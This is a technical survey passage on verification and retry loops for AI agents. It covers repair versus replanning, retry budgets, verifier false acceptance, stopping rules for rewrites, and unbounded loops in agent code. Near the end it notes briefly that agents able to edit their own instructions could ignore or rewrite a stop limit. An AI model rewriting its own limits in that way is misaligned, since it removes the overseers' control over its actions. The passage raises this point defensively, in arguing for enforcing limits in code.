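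Whether an agent should repair a plan also depends on which step fails. With the baseline switch point of 32%, it should repair a ten-step chain only if one of the last three steps fails. If the ten steps are split into two chains of five, it should repair after a failure in any of the last three steps of either chain, or six of the ten steps.

In an outage investigation, five specialists might work independently while a coordinator merges their summaries. A failure by one specialist then affects only that specialist's summary and the merged report. On average, a failure affects 1.8 of the six actions, compared with 3.5 if the six formed a chain. This supports rerunning only the specialists whose evidence is lacking. The formula gives an upper limit on the number of actions affected, because an equivalent replacement can leave later steps intact. For example, a new flight with the same arrival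 time does not change the hotel booking.

The agent can check how far the damage extends before deciding whether to repair the plan or replace it. Suppose that 10% or 60% of the plan is affected, with equal probability, and that changes are free. Without checking, the agent does best by replanning, for a payoff of 37. If it knew the extent of the damage, it could repair the plan in the 10% case, which would raise the average payoff to 38.2. The check is therefore worth up to 1.2, or 40% of the cost of writing a new plan. If the damage is certain to exceed the switch point, the check is worth nothing and the agent should replan immediately.

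Tewari assumes that each repair makes the plan harder to work with. Under that assumption, the best policy is to repair a few times and then rebuild, as long as the accumulated difficulty eventually outweighs the extra work of making a new plan.

Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI, and discloses possible holdings whose value the paper's themes could affect. A separate program evaluated the basic model 1.6 million times and found no violation of its claims. This is good evidence that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that real repairs behave as the model assumes. Tewari ran no experiments with agents. The theory also fits some failures better than others because it begins with a broken action, such as a cancelled flight. An investigation can complete every step of its plan and still miss the cause because nobody thought to check the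 background jobs. No action broke in that case, so d is zero even though the plan is inadequate.

### Travel plans after a cancellation

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests three ways to revise an itinerary after a flight, hotel or attraction becomes unavailable. The tests cover 500 cases with one disruption and 200 with two or three at once.

In full replanning, a language model extracted the traveller's requirements. A constraint solver (a program that searches for combinations meeting every condition) then built a new itinerary without trying to preserve the old one. In hierarchical repair, a planning program with no language model first changed only the affected part, then widened the repair if that did not work. In local editing, a language model added, replaced or deleted individual items. The table gives the results with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the language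 model.

| Method | Success, one disruption | Success, several | Itinerary kept, one disruption | Itinerary kept, several | Tokens per case, one disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning | 97.0% | 93.0% | 65% | 57% | 1,369 |
| Hierarchical repair | 96.8% | 89.0% | 93% | 87% | 0 |
| Local editing | 87.8% | 67.0% | 93% | 86% | 23,469 |

Success in the single-disruption cases includes recognising 125 itineraries that no revision could save. The shares of the itinerary kept cover successful revisions only.

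No method was best on every measure. Full replanning and hierarchical repair solved almost the same number of single-disruption cases, but repair kept far more of the itinerary. Of the 200 cases with several disruptions, both methods solved 167, full replanning alone solved 19, and repair alone solved 11. Full replanning therefore solved eight more, but a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five, so its lead could be due to chance. Tewari cites this result as an example of replanning overtaking repair when damage is deep, but placed the results on the theory's map by hand and fitted no parameters to them.

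The choice of language model mattered more than the choice between the two leading methods. Full replanning solved 97.0% of the single-disruption cases with Gemini but only 84.6% with DeepSeek V4 Flash, well below hierarchical repair. Local editing used about 17 times as many tokens as full replanning, even though it usually changed only one item. Hierarchical repair typically took about two seconds, but it reached its 300-second limit in 12 of the 200 cases with several disruptions.

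Yuan and colleagues caution that the methods also differed in feedback, available options and budgets, so the results do not isolate the effect of replacing the whole plan. No method had to discover what had gone wrong, because each received the disruptions and the updated travel data at the start. The benchmark provides evidence about how much of a plan to change, but it doesn't test whether a new plan finds better evidence.

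### Measured gains from replanning

Some results that appear to support replanning come from loops that gather no new evidence. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025), a judge model criticised recorded sequences of people's household actions, such as making a sandwich, and a second model revised them. After one round, 62% of the sequences needed no further changes, rising to 89% after two rounds and 96.5% after three.

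No tools ran between rounds, so the loop counts as regeneration in the terms used here. The percentages also measure when the changes stopped, which can happen before the sequence is correct. With DeepSeek-R1 as judge, the loop identified only 62% to 68% of the errors marked by human annotators, no better than a single pass. A judge that misses about a third of the errors can soon stop raising objections while errors remain.

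*I2O2I-Nav* (Shu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests acting again after a failed check more directly. It simulates a robot that has to leave one building, travel outdoors, enter another building and find an object there. A distance check determines whether the robot has finished the outdoor journey. For every other stage, a vision-language model, Kimi K2.6, judges from up to four images whether the robot has finished. The system accepts a verdict of completion if the model's stated confidence is at least 0.7. Otherwise the agent writes a new plan for the stage, up to three times, and continues from where the robot is standing. Shu and colleagues compared this agent with a fixed sequence of the same navigation models.

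| Task | Fixed sequence | With checks and replanning |
|---|---|---|
| Leave a building and reach an outdoor goal | 14.0% | 30.5% |
| Reach a building and enter it | 12.5% | 32.5% |
| Complete the full mission | 1.15% (2 of 174) | 4.02% (7 of 174) |

The agent improved most at leaving and entering buildings, where robots often stopped at a doorway and reported that the task was complete. A wrong report ended the mission, so checking first could help even if the new plan was no better.

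Replanning helped much less when the robot had to search for something. In separate tests of object search, success rose only from 38.0% to 40.5%, while the average distance travelled more than doubled, from 21 to 46 metres. In the full missions, robots that reached the final search succeeded at nearly the same rate with the fixed sequence (2 of 10) as with checks and replanning (7 of 33). Shu and colleagues added the checks, the division into smaller steps and the replanning together, so their results do not show how much each contributed. Their appendix describes a control that gives the robot the same extra actions without the checks, but the main results do not include it.

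VeriMAP comes closest to isolating the effect of replanning. Xu and colleagues compared the full system, which allows up to five rounds of planning, with a version that runs one plan once. They made the same comparison for a simpler system, whose verifier checks each step against its instructions without using checks written by the planner.

| Test | VeriMAP, one pass | VeriMAP, full | Gain | Gain with the simpler verifier |
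|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions across several documents | 75.4% | 78.2% | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 91.2% | 93.9% | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Harder programs (BigCodeBench-Hard) | 31.1% | 40.5% | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 89.2% | 93.6% | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Olympiad mathematics | 32.0% | 41.2% | 9.2 | 5.4 |

VeriMAP's largest gains were on hard mathematics and programming, where a new plan offers another approach to the problem. The 9.5-point gain on the harder programming tasks, however, amounts to only seven of 74 tasks. VeriMAP gained 2.8 points, or 14 of 500 questions, on questions that span several documents. These most closely resemble an investigation, because the agent has to search for its evidence.

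Because of its verifier, the simpler system gained nothing on those programs. It ended 71.6% of tasks with a wrong program. The reported error rates imply that the verifier had accepted all of these programs, and replanning cannot correct an output that has already passed verification.

A stronger planner did not always make VeriMAP better than a single agent. With Claude Sonnet 4 as planner and the smaller GPT-4o-mini carrying out the steps, VeriMAP answered 64.6% of the document questions, while a single Claude agent with the same tools answered 84.4%.

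Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of replanning, because the one-pass version also could not retry individual steps. It passed any result that failed its check on to the next step. The gains therefore come from both retrying steps, with up to three attempts at each, and replanning, with up to five plans.

An outage team could separate these effects by testing four treatments on the same set of rejected reports: rewriting the report, rerunning the original plan, rerunning only the specialists named in the list of gaps, and writing a new plan. All treatments that use tools should have the same budget, and engineers should grade the results without knowing which treatment produced them. Rerunning the original plan is an essential control because a second attempt sometimes succeeds by chance, and a new plan is worth the extra work only if it does better than a rerun.

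## How many retries are worth allowing

Any rerun may succeed by chance, so a larger retry budget lets a system release more correct outputs. It also gives the verifier more chances to accept a wrong one. The balance depends on what a retry does with the previous output. A fresh attempt discards it, whereas a rewrite may spoil parts that were already correct. A replan in GSAR combines the two, because the agents gather new evidence but build on their old summaries and the judge's explanation.

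### Fresh attempts

Suppose a system releases the first output that passes verification, and releases nothing if all N attempts fail. Each attempt is correct with chance p. The verifier accepts correct outputs at rate v and wrong ones at rate f, so an attempt passes with chance

s = pv + (1 − p)f

At least one of the N attempts passes with chance 1 − (1 − s)^N, and an output that passes is correct with chance pv / s. The chance of releasing a correct output is therefore

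(pv / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that the same formula holds if the system makes all N attempts and picks one at random from those that passed. The table uses p = 0.4, v = 0.9 and f = 0.2.

| Attempts allowed | Correct output released | Wrong output released | Nothing released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 12% | 52% |
| 2 | 55% | 18% | 27% |
| 3 | 64% | 21% | 14% |
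| 5 | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| 10 | 75% | 25% | 0% |

Allowing five attempts instead of one doubles both the correct and the wrong releases. Three quarters of released outputs are correct regardless of the number of attempts, so the system can release correct outputs for at most 75% of tasks.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that because of this ceiling, a weak model cannot catch up with a strong one through retries if its passing outputs are correct less often than the strong model's first attempts. In the example, a model that is correct 80% of the time on a single try beats unlimited retries with the weaker one. They confirmed this on short programming tasks, using the ordinary tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to judge correctness. Several weaker models could not have matched one attempt by GPT-4o, however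 many retries they were allowed.

### Why later attempts are less trustworthy

So far every task has had the same difficulty. Suppose instead that half the tasks are easy (p = 0.8) and half are hard (p = 0.05), with the same verifier. The table shows the calculation for 1,000 such tasks, and its last column repeats it for a better verifier with a false acceptance rate of 5%.

| Attempt | Correct releases | Wrong releases | Share correct | Share correct if f is 5% |
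|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 383 | 115 | 77% | 93% |
| Second | 104 | 77 | 57% | 84% |
| Third | 34 | 57 | 37% | 69% |
| Fourth | 15 | 43 | 26% | 57% |
| Fifth | 9 | 33 | 21% | 52% |

The verifier works as well on the third attempt as on the first, but the remaining tasks are harder because most easy tasks pass early and leave the loop. Hard tasks make up half of the total at the start, 76% of those left after one rejection and 91% of those left after two.

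If a wrong release does C times as much harm as a correct one does good, another attempt is worthwhile only while the share of correct releases exceeds C / (1 + C). For C = 1 the threshold is 50%, so the system should stop after two attempts, or after five with the better verifier. For C = 2 it should stop after one. For C = 4 the threshold is 80%, and with the weaker verifier even the first attempt does more harm than good. These limits apply even if computation is free.

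Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real programs. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When the ratio of harm to benefit was high enough, the best number was zero. With further attempts, the share of released programs that were wrong rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, for reasons the researchers could not identify. Their verifier never rejected a correct program, whereas a judge of outage reports would certainly reject some correct reports.

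Agents' tasks vary in difficulty in much the same way. Iyengar examined the results of 175 agent systems on the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified. Every system failed on the same 26 issues, and fewer than 5% of the systems resolved each of another 41. On a set of 128 mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B solved an average of 27% per try. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten tries would have solved 96% of them at least once, but the measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

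The false acceptance rate also depends on which model writes the outputs. Iyengar compared 17 models on programming tasks and found that the ordinary tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B but 31% of those by GPT-4o. The paper presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but they had reported that weaker models produce more false positives. The results are compatible because Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong. If GPT-4o solved 90% of tasks and Vicuna 10%, about 3% of GPT-4o's passing programs would be wrong and about 12% of Vicuna's. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but the tests miss a larger share of them, so a team that changes the model writing the outputs has to measure f again.

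### A limit that does not depend on difficulty

A team often doesn't know how difficult its tasks are. Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, give two bounds for this case. Their paper concerns robots, but the bounds apply to any loop that proposes and checks outputs. Over q attempts, the chance of releasing a wrong output is at most q·f. The chance of releasing nothing is at most

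(1 − v·p₁)(1 − v·p₂) … (1 − v·p_q)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances that each attempt is correct, given that the system gets that far.

Suppose a team tolerates a wrong release in 5% of cases and no release in 10%, with v = 0.9 and p = 0.4 on every attempt. Meeting the no-release limit takes at least six attempts. If f is 0.5%, the wrong-release limit allows up to ten, so any budget from six to ten meets both limits. If f is 2%, it allows only two, and the bounds cannot guarantee both limits at any budget. The bound q·f is cautious for tasks the agent can often do. In this example, even with f at 2%, the true chance of a wrong release never exceeds about 3%. For tasks the agent cannot do at all, q·f is close to the true chance as long as q·f is small.

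Longer tasks need more retries. An agent that gets each of 50 steps right 90% of the time completes a correct plan in only 0.5% of attempts. It would take almost 500 fresh attempts to bring the chance of releasing nothing below 10%. If feedback from each failure doubled the chance of success, nine rounds would be enough. Soh and Lim prove more generally that the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with task length unless feedback multiplies the chance of success from round to round. They did not measure whether real feedback does this.

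### Choosing the budget from a pilot

Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, replaces assumed values of p, v and f with measured ones. A team runs the agent many times on each task in a sample (32 times in most of the tests) and records which outputs were correct and which the verifier accepted. SPLIT uses these records to estimate how much the tasks vary in difficulty, how accurate the verifier is and how often its mistakes repeat. It then calculates the expected success of each candidate combination of models, attempts, judge calls and acceptance thresholds that fits the budget, and selects the best.

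On tasks outside the pilot, the best version of SPLIT for each setting came within 0.02 to 0.65 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. Part of that gap arises because some fixed rules were easy to beat. The rule "use the strongest model" lost about 12 points on mathematics because small budgets did not cover even one attempt, which left nothing to submit. On competitive programming problems with real tests, SPLIT's lead over that rule was only 0.32 points and could be due to chance.

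The method works better for ranking options than for forecasting success. On those programming problems, its largest forecasting error averaged between 3.2 and 8.5 points depending on the budget, but most of the error affected all options equally, so the option it chose averaged at most 1.2 points below the best. The method also needs a pilot that resembles later use. When the pilot was small and contained only the oldest of the 175 agent systems, every forecasting method badly underestimated the newer ones.

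For software agents, the best acceptance threshold depended on how many attempts remained. A 32-billion-parameter agent resolved 32.5% of SWE-bench Verified issues when it submitted its only patch unchecked. Requiring a score of at least 0.5 from a language-model verifier lowered this to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. SPLIT selected no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. A false rejection adds one run if retries remain, but on the last attempt it leaves the agent with no output to submit.

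That advice reflects the scoring, which treats a wrong patch as no worse than a missing one. When a wrong output does harm, as in an automatic repair during an outage, the last attempt still needs a check.

The agent can also make all the attempts and submit the one with the highest score. With two or more attempts, this beat every fixed threshold on the software issues. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from many verifiers gave about 43% correct, while checking with a single judge call gave 46% to 49%.

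Retrying with a different model helps less than you might expect, because models tend to fail on the same tasks. Mixing one pair of models on mathematics problems produced a gain of 1.6 points, while a calculation that assumed independent failures had predicted 5.

A pilot for outage reports that ran 32 investigations of each of 50 past outages would take 1,600 runs and need stored copies of everything the specialists might query. A smaller pilot would still be useful, because one investigation per outage gives rough values for v, f and the average p. But it cannot measure how difficulty varies, which determines the value of later retries.

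### Many tasks with one shared budget

A separate cap for each task can waste effort when a system has a queue of tasks. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) proves that the system should give every task one attempt, remove those that pass, and only then retry the rest. Here too, a failure is evidence that the task is hard, so an untried task is more likely to succeed. The result holds for imperfect verifiers as long as J, the verifier's discrimination, is above zero.

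On real software issues from SWE-bench Lite, this method solved as many issues as retrying each one with no limit until it passed, and it used 17 to 36 times fewer attempts. The agent ran on DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a model from 2024. A loop capped at two or three retries already avoids most of that waste, so it would gain much less from the method. The proof also counts only correct releases and subtracts nothing for wrong ones, so it settles the order of attempts but not when to stop.

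Meir and colleagues also report preliminary experiments in which starting fresh worked better than showing the model its previous wrong answer. Outages rarely form a queue, but a team processing a backlog of old incidents overnight could use the method unchanged.

### Asking the judge again

Instead of retrying the task, a system can repeat the check and follow the majority of several verdicts. Let v₁ and f₁ be the acceptance rates for correct and wrong outputs with one verdict, and v_k and f_k the rates with the majority of k. Iyengar proves that, when the system can make unlimited attempts at a task, the share of released outputs that are correct falls if

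f_k / f₁ > v_k / v₁

Collecting more verdicts hurts when it raises the acceptance rate of wrong outputs by a larger factor than that of correct ones. This can happen because judges tend to make the same mistakes. If most judges would accept a wrong answer, a majority vote is more likely to accept it than a single judge is.

Iyengar tested this with verdicts from eight language-model judges, drawing one at random for each call. On the mathematics problems of MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Going from one verdict to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. Acceptance rose proportionally more for wrong answers, so the extra verdicts lowered precision. Final success changed only slightly, by between −0.3 and +0.1 points.

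On GPQA, collecting nine verdicts per answer reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and increased that of correct ones by 7%. This raised the success rate by 1.2 points with four attempts and by 4.8 points with 64. A team can check whether repeated verdicts help with its own judge by collecting them on a labelled sample.

### When to stop rewriting

A rewrite starts from the existing output, so its value depends on how likely that output is to be correct already. Call this belief b. With α as the fix rate and β as the damage rate, the output is correct after one more round with chance

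b(1 − β) + (1 − b)α

Subtracting b gives the gain from the round:

(1 − b)α − bβ

The gain is positive only while b is below α / (α + β). VRR-Stop, the stopping rule in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, ends the loop when b reaches that value. This threshold matches the earlier cost-based limit for accepting, with b in place of 1 − x and the cost of rewriting set to zero.

The loop has to estimate b from the verifier's votes. VRR-Stop asks the verifier eight times per round and begins with the share of first drafts that are correct. If a of the eight votes are to accept, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the output is correct by

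(v / f)^a · ((1 − v) / (1 − f))^(8 − a)

In the paper's main test, 70% of first drafts were correct, v was 0.82, f was 0.36 and the stopping point was 29%. If five of the eight votes approve a draft, the estimated chance that it is correct is 75%, so the loop should stop. With only four approvals the chance falls to 27%, just below the stopping point, so the loop should rewrite. In the most favourable setting, the stopping point was 95% and the loop needed seven votes to stop.

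The jump from a single vote is unrealistically large because the formula treats the eight votes as independent. Iyengar's results show that a judge's repeated verdicts tend to share mistakes, as do verdicts from different judges, so the belief should usually move less.

Stopping points differ just as much between tasks for a more recent model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The fix and damage rates that Stav and colleagues measured imply a stopping point of 1.00 for logic formulas (where rewriting did no damage), 0.37 for open reasoning questions and 0.13 for the expert exam. A loop that rewrites every answer with a belief below 0.80 would suit the logic formulas but damage correct answers on the other two tasks.

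### What happened under a bad repair prompt

The main test used 500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, with Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, as both writer and verifier. To make rewriting unreliable, the test gave the model an altered copy of the problem whenever it rewrote an answer, while the verifier and the final grading used the original. In one case, "every 10 minutes" became "every 17 minutes". The first answer, 75 dollars, was correct but got four of eight votes. The rewrite, based on the altered text, gave 40 dollars and got six votes.

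| Policy | Correct at the end | Average rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 70.0% | 0 |
| One rewrite for every answer | 24.6% | 1 |
| Three rewrites | 12.2% | 3 |
| Five rewrites | 11.6% | 5 |
| Stop when most votes accept | 69.0% | 0.92 |
| VRR-Stop | 72.2% | 0.72 |

VRR-Stop beat always rewriting five times by 60.6 points, but the rewrite prompt was so bad that this was not a realistic alternative. Its lead over not rewriting at all was 2.2 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. With the true error rates in place of its own estimates, the rule scored 69.4%, slightly worse than not rewriting.

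That odd result probably occurred because the rule underestimated the false acceptance rate by 0.19 and so gave acceptances more weight. With an estimate that low, four votes are enough to stop. Stopping early helps when rewriting spoils 79% of correct answers.

The test shows what a loop can do when the rewriter misunderstands the task, but it doesn't measure how often that happens, because the researchers introduced the misunderstanding deliberately. A second experiment has the same limitation. Accuracy rose from 45% to 87% over two rewrites and fell to 12% by the sixth. However, the first drafts were capped at 256 tokens, which left plenty to fix, and the altered prompts began in the third round. The peak at two rewrites therefore reflects the experiment's design and isn't evidence for a limit of two.

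Similar damage can occur without sabotage, though, as it did when wrong checklists broke correct tool calls in LeVine and colleagues' tests.

### Other settings and a fallback

The paper also reports this comparison for other models and tasks. In the table, "altered" means the rewriter saw a changed problem, and BFCL tests tool calling. VRR-Guard is a fallback that keeps the best version so far.

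| Setting | Fix rate | Damage rate | Stopping point | No rewriting | Five rewrites | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B | 42% | 2% | 0.95 | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| GSM8K altered, Qwen2.5-3B | 32% | 79% | 0.29 | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| GSM8K altered, Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 91% | 0.00 | 87.5% | 7.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| GSM8K altered, Mistral-7B | 1% | 86% | 0.02 | 50.7% | 4.7% | 46.3% | 48.7% |
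| GSM8K altered, Llama-3-8B | 5% | 94% | 0.05 | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 2% | 62% | 0.03 | 79.8% | 15.0% | 79.8% | 79.6% |
| BFCL single calls, Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 62% | 0.19 | 81.2% | 37.2% | 78.2% | 81.0% |

In the first row, where the prompt was sound, five rewrites scored highest, and VRR-Stop lost three points by stopping too soon. A stopping rule therefore protects against rewrites that make the output worse, but it gives up some improvement when rewriting works.

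The Llama row shows the rule failing. The verifier accepted 39% of correct answers and 36% of wrong ones, so J was 0.03 and its votes carried almost no information. VRR-Stop estimates the verifier's error rates from the pattern of votes, without labelled answers, and that pattern can't separate correct answers from wrong ones when the verifier accepts both at nearly the same rate. It estimated the false rejection rate at 8% when the true rate was 61%, so it treated rejections as strong evidence of error and kept rewriting correct answers. The estimate was further off with 300 problems (8%) than with 120 (27%). With the true rates, the rule would have left the answers alone and kept accuracy at 80.3%. Grading a small sample of outputs would have revealed the problem before anyone switched the loop on.

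VRR-Guard needs no estimates. It keeps the first draft unless a rewrite gets at least five more votes out of eight, then compares each later rewrite with the version it has kept. The margin matters most when the verifier is poor. In the Llama setting, keeping the version with the most votes did 45 points worse.

VRR-Guard did better than VRR-Stop in four of the seven settings and equally well in one, and it never scored more than two points below no rewriting. It looks like the safer default, but the researchers chose its margin of five by replaying these same seven settings, so it may look better here than it would in other settings. It also needs all five rewrites and 48 votes per output before it can choose, whereas VRR-Stop averaged less than one rewrite in the main test.

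Nobody knows how much GSAR's score varies when the judge scores the same text twice, so a similar margin for GSAR would have to come from graded reports.

### Later rewrites do less

The fix and damage rates in the table come from the first rewrite. If they stayed constant, the formula would predict 94% correct after five rewrites in the favourable setting, but the actual figure was 87.5%. In the main stress test, it would predict 29% after three rewrites, but the actual figure was 12.2%. The shortfall in the favourable setting probably arises because the answers still wrong after several rounds are the hard ones, as with fresh attempts. A designer who measures α once and applies it to every round will therefore allow too many rounds.

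This fits what LeVine and colleagues found with stronger models, where results levelled off after the first revision. Together, the two studies suggest allowing one or two rewrites, though the second may not be worthwhile. Neither study covers long reports, and neither VRR-Stop's small models nor the 32-billion-parameter agent in Iyengar's tests is close to the best agents of late 2026. Better models may fix more errors per round, but their first drafts may also contain only harder errors, which would reduce the gain from each rewrite. The right budget for them could therefore be higher or lower.

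### GSAR's budget of two or three

GSAR allows two replans by default. Kamelhar recommends a budget of two or three because the runs "never needed more than 3 replans" to pass when the input was recoverable. The experiments only simulated recovery, so they do not support this figure. The paper defines a suitable measure, the average number of replans per accepted report, but gives no values for it.

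The word "recoverable" also weakens the claim. If it covers only reports that eventually passed, it excludes those that ran out of budget, some of which might have passed on a fourth replan.

A limit of two replans may still be sensible, because replanning takes a lot of compute and the evidence on fresh attempts and rewrites favors small limits. But a replan that finds a new log gives the agent new information, so the gains from replanning may not shrink at the same rate as those from fresh attempts and rewrites.

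The break-even test for trying a rewrite before a replan also works one level up, for trying another replan before handing the case to an engineer. Let H be the cost of the engineer, R that of the replan and E that of an error. If the replan turns a share g of the reports that reach it into correct, accepted ones and a share w into wrong, accepted ones, it is worthwhile when

g > R / H + w(E / H − 1)

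If an engineer costs 100, a replan 20 and an error 500, the replan has to rescue more than 28% of the reports that reach it when w is 2%, and more than 40% when w is 5%. Both g and w have to be measured separately for the first, second and third replan, because an average over all three would not show that the third is no longer worth its cost. Rewrites cost less, so they are justified at a lower rescue rate. This is a reason to count rewrites and replans separately, whatever mechanism enforces the caps.

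## Making the loop end, and what to release when it does

A retry budget works only if the program counts every retry. GSAR's pseudocode counts replans but not rewrites, so it can run forever.

### The missing counter in GSAR

Kamelhar describes the loop in pseudocode, which amounts to the following steps:

1. Set the number of replans, k, to 0. Draw up a plan, run the specialists, merge their summaries into a report and have the judge score it.
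2. If the score is 0.80 or more, return the report.
3. If the judge abstained or the score is below 0.65, check k. If k has reached its maximum, which is 2 by default, mark the report as degraded and stop. Otherwise revise the plan, run the specialists again and add 1 to k.
4. If the score is between the two thresholds, rewrite the report.
5. Have the judge score the new report, then return to step 2.

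The outage report scores 0.757, so the system rewrites it. If the new version scores 0.75, the system rewrites that too. Because k is still 0, the limit of two replans never applies, and the system keeps rewriting for as long as the score stays in the middle band.

Kamelhar writes that the replan budget guarantees termination and that the system makes only one rewrite per score evaluation. But each rewrite leads to a new evaluation, which allows another rewrite. In the paper's worked example, a report that still fails after a rewrite moves on to replanning. That rule would stop the repeated rewrites, but the pseudocode doesn't implement it.

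Scores often vary from one version to the next, so many runs would leave the middle band by chance. The risk that the loop never ends is greatest at temperature 0, the setting Kamelhar used, because a model then usually gives the same output for the same input. If the writer returns the report unchanged and the judge gives it the same label, every later round will be the same. The experiments could not reveal this fault because the test program simulated only one rewrite.

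The loop also checks the score before it checks for an abstention. If the judge abstains but its labels score 0.80 or more, the system releases the report, although according to the text an abstention should lead to replanning. When the replan budget runs out, the system returns the latest report even if an earlier one scored higher.

The version below corrects these faults. K is the maximum number of replans, and R is the maximum number of rewrites for each plan.

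```
plan = make_plan(alert)
report = investigate(plan)
replans = 0
rewrites = 0
versions = empty list

repeat:
    verdict = judge(report)
    add (report, verdict) to versions

    if verdict is not an abstention and score >= 0.80:
        return report, "accepted"

    if verdict is not an abstention and score >= 0.65
            and rewrites < R:
        report = rewrite(report, verdict)
        rewrites = rewrites + 1

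    else if replans < K:
        plan = revise(plan, verdict)
        report = investigate(plan)
        replans = replans + 1
        rewrites = 0

    else:
        return fallback(versions), "not accepted"
```

Each pass through the loop either ends the run, uses one of the R rewrites for the current plan, or uses one of the K replans. The specialists therefore run at most K + 1 times and the judge at most (K + 1)(R + 1) times. With K = 2 and R = 1, there are at most three rounds of tool use and six verdicts. If an investigation takes 20 units of work and a rewrite or a verdict takes 1, a run takes at most 69 units, compared with 21 for a report that passes immediately.

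GSAR treats an unreadable reply from the judge as an abstention and replans. A system that repeats the judge call instead needs a separate limit on repeats. Allowing one repeat for each failed call would raise the maximum number of calls from six to twelve.

### Unbounded loops in published code

Hou and colleagues looked for this kind of fault in 6,549 agent projects. Their scanner translates each project's code into a common list of model calls, tool calls, loops, limits and updates to stored messages. It links these in a graph, including connections that an agent framework makes without an explicit loop in the code. It then searches the graph for cycles that repeat expensive calls or keep adding to stored data, and checks whether a limit covers each one.

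The scan produced 340 candidate faults in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 discarded those it classified as harmless, leaving 74. Two of the researchers reviewed these independently and initially agreed on 94.6%. They confirmed 68 as faults, a precision of 91.9%. In the six false alarms, the loop did have a limit, but the scanner could not trace it to where it was set, such as a counter outside the loop.

Seventeen of the confirmed faults, across ten projects, were retry loops. One was in LiteRAG, whose planner repeatedly asks a model for a plan until it gets one that the program can read and accept. The code ignores reading errors and resets the success flag when it rejects a plan, so either failure leads back to the same model call without increasing a counter. GSAR's rewrite step has the same structure.

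These figures do not give the share of agents that have the fault. The sample contains only public Python projects with at least one star on GitHub that use one of eight frameworks, and private production code may be better or worse. The scanner also misses faults. Hou and colleagues ran two general language-model checkers on the 264 projects with candidates and found seven more, but they made no such comparison for the other 6,285 projects. The filtering step is also unstable, since two repeat runs kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed faults.

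The figures also don't show how often a loop fails to end. LiteRAG's loop ends as soon as the model returns an acceptable plan, which may happen on the first try nearly every time.

### What makes a limit effective

A limit has to cover the whole path that can repeat. GSAR's cap on replans fails because the rewriting path bypasses it. Hou and colleagues describe a similar mistake in programs where one agent calls another. Capping the inner agent's turns doesn't end the loop if an outer evaluator can keep calling that agent.

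Limits at several levels also multiply. Suppose a policy allows three investigations per report, five specialists per investigation, 20 steps per specialist, and three attempts at each tool call. Together, these limits allow 900 tool calls for a single report. A total budget for the report prevents this, provided all the agents draw on it.

The limit also has to be in program code that the agent cannot change. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agents could edit any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions. An agent with that access could ignore or rewrite an instruction to stop after three attempts. Relying on the model to end the loop is no safer. Hou and colleagues do not count an exit as a limit if it depends on the model deciding to stop calling tools.

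Common agent frameworks already provide ways to stop a loop. According to Hou and colleagues, LangChain and CrewAI cap the number of iterations, LangGraph has a recursion limit, the OpenAI Agents SDK caps the number of turns, and AutoGen lets developers define stopping conditions. LangChain's documentation warns that disabling its cap may cause an infinite loop. When an agent exceeds the OpenAI limit, the SDK raises an error, so the calling program still has to determine what the user receives.

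These limits do not prevent the problem by themselves. LangGraph and AutoGen projects accounted for 45 of the 68 confirmed faults. This does not show the two frameworks are riskier, because the study does not report how many projects used each. Teams should still set their limits explicitly rather than rely on defaults, which can change with an update.

It should also test them, for example by replacing the judge with a stub that always returns the same score. With K = 2 and R = 1, a constant score of 0.75 should produce exactly six judge calls, and a constant score of 0.50 should produce exactly three. GSAR's published loop would fail the first test because it would never finish.

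Afoud and Wu put all such decisions in ordinary code. In their VReAct design, each level of checking allows a fixed number of rejections. When these run out, the agent declines to answer and names the level that failed. They compared this design with a standard agent in a five-question pilot. When limited to 12 steps, the standard agent used all 12 on every question without answering. Without the limit, it kept calling the same tool until the model provider refused further requests.

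The simplest version with checks answered correctly in eight of ten runs and declined to answer in the other two. The runs were two passes through the same five questions, and the second repeated the first exactly, so the result amounts to four of five questions. The checks may not explain this result, because the version also had a rule against repeating an action. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this rule alone could have prevented the endless tool calls.

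A budget can also be too small once the system divides it among subtasks. When a planner split each question into four subtasks, each subtask got three steps, just enough to search, read one passage and answer. A failed search left too few steps for another attempt. Only one run in ten was correct, although errors carried over from earlier subtasks also contributed to the failures.

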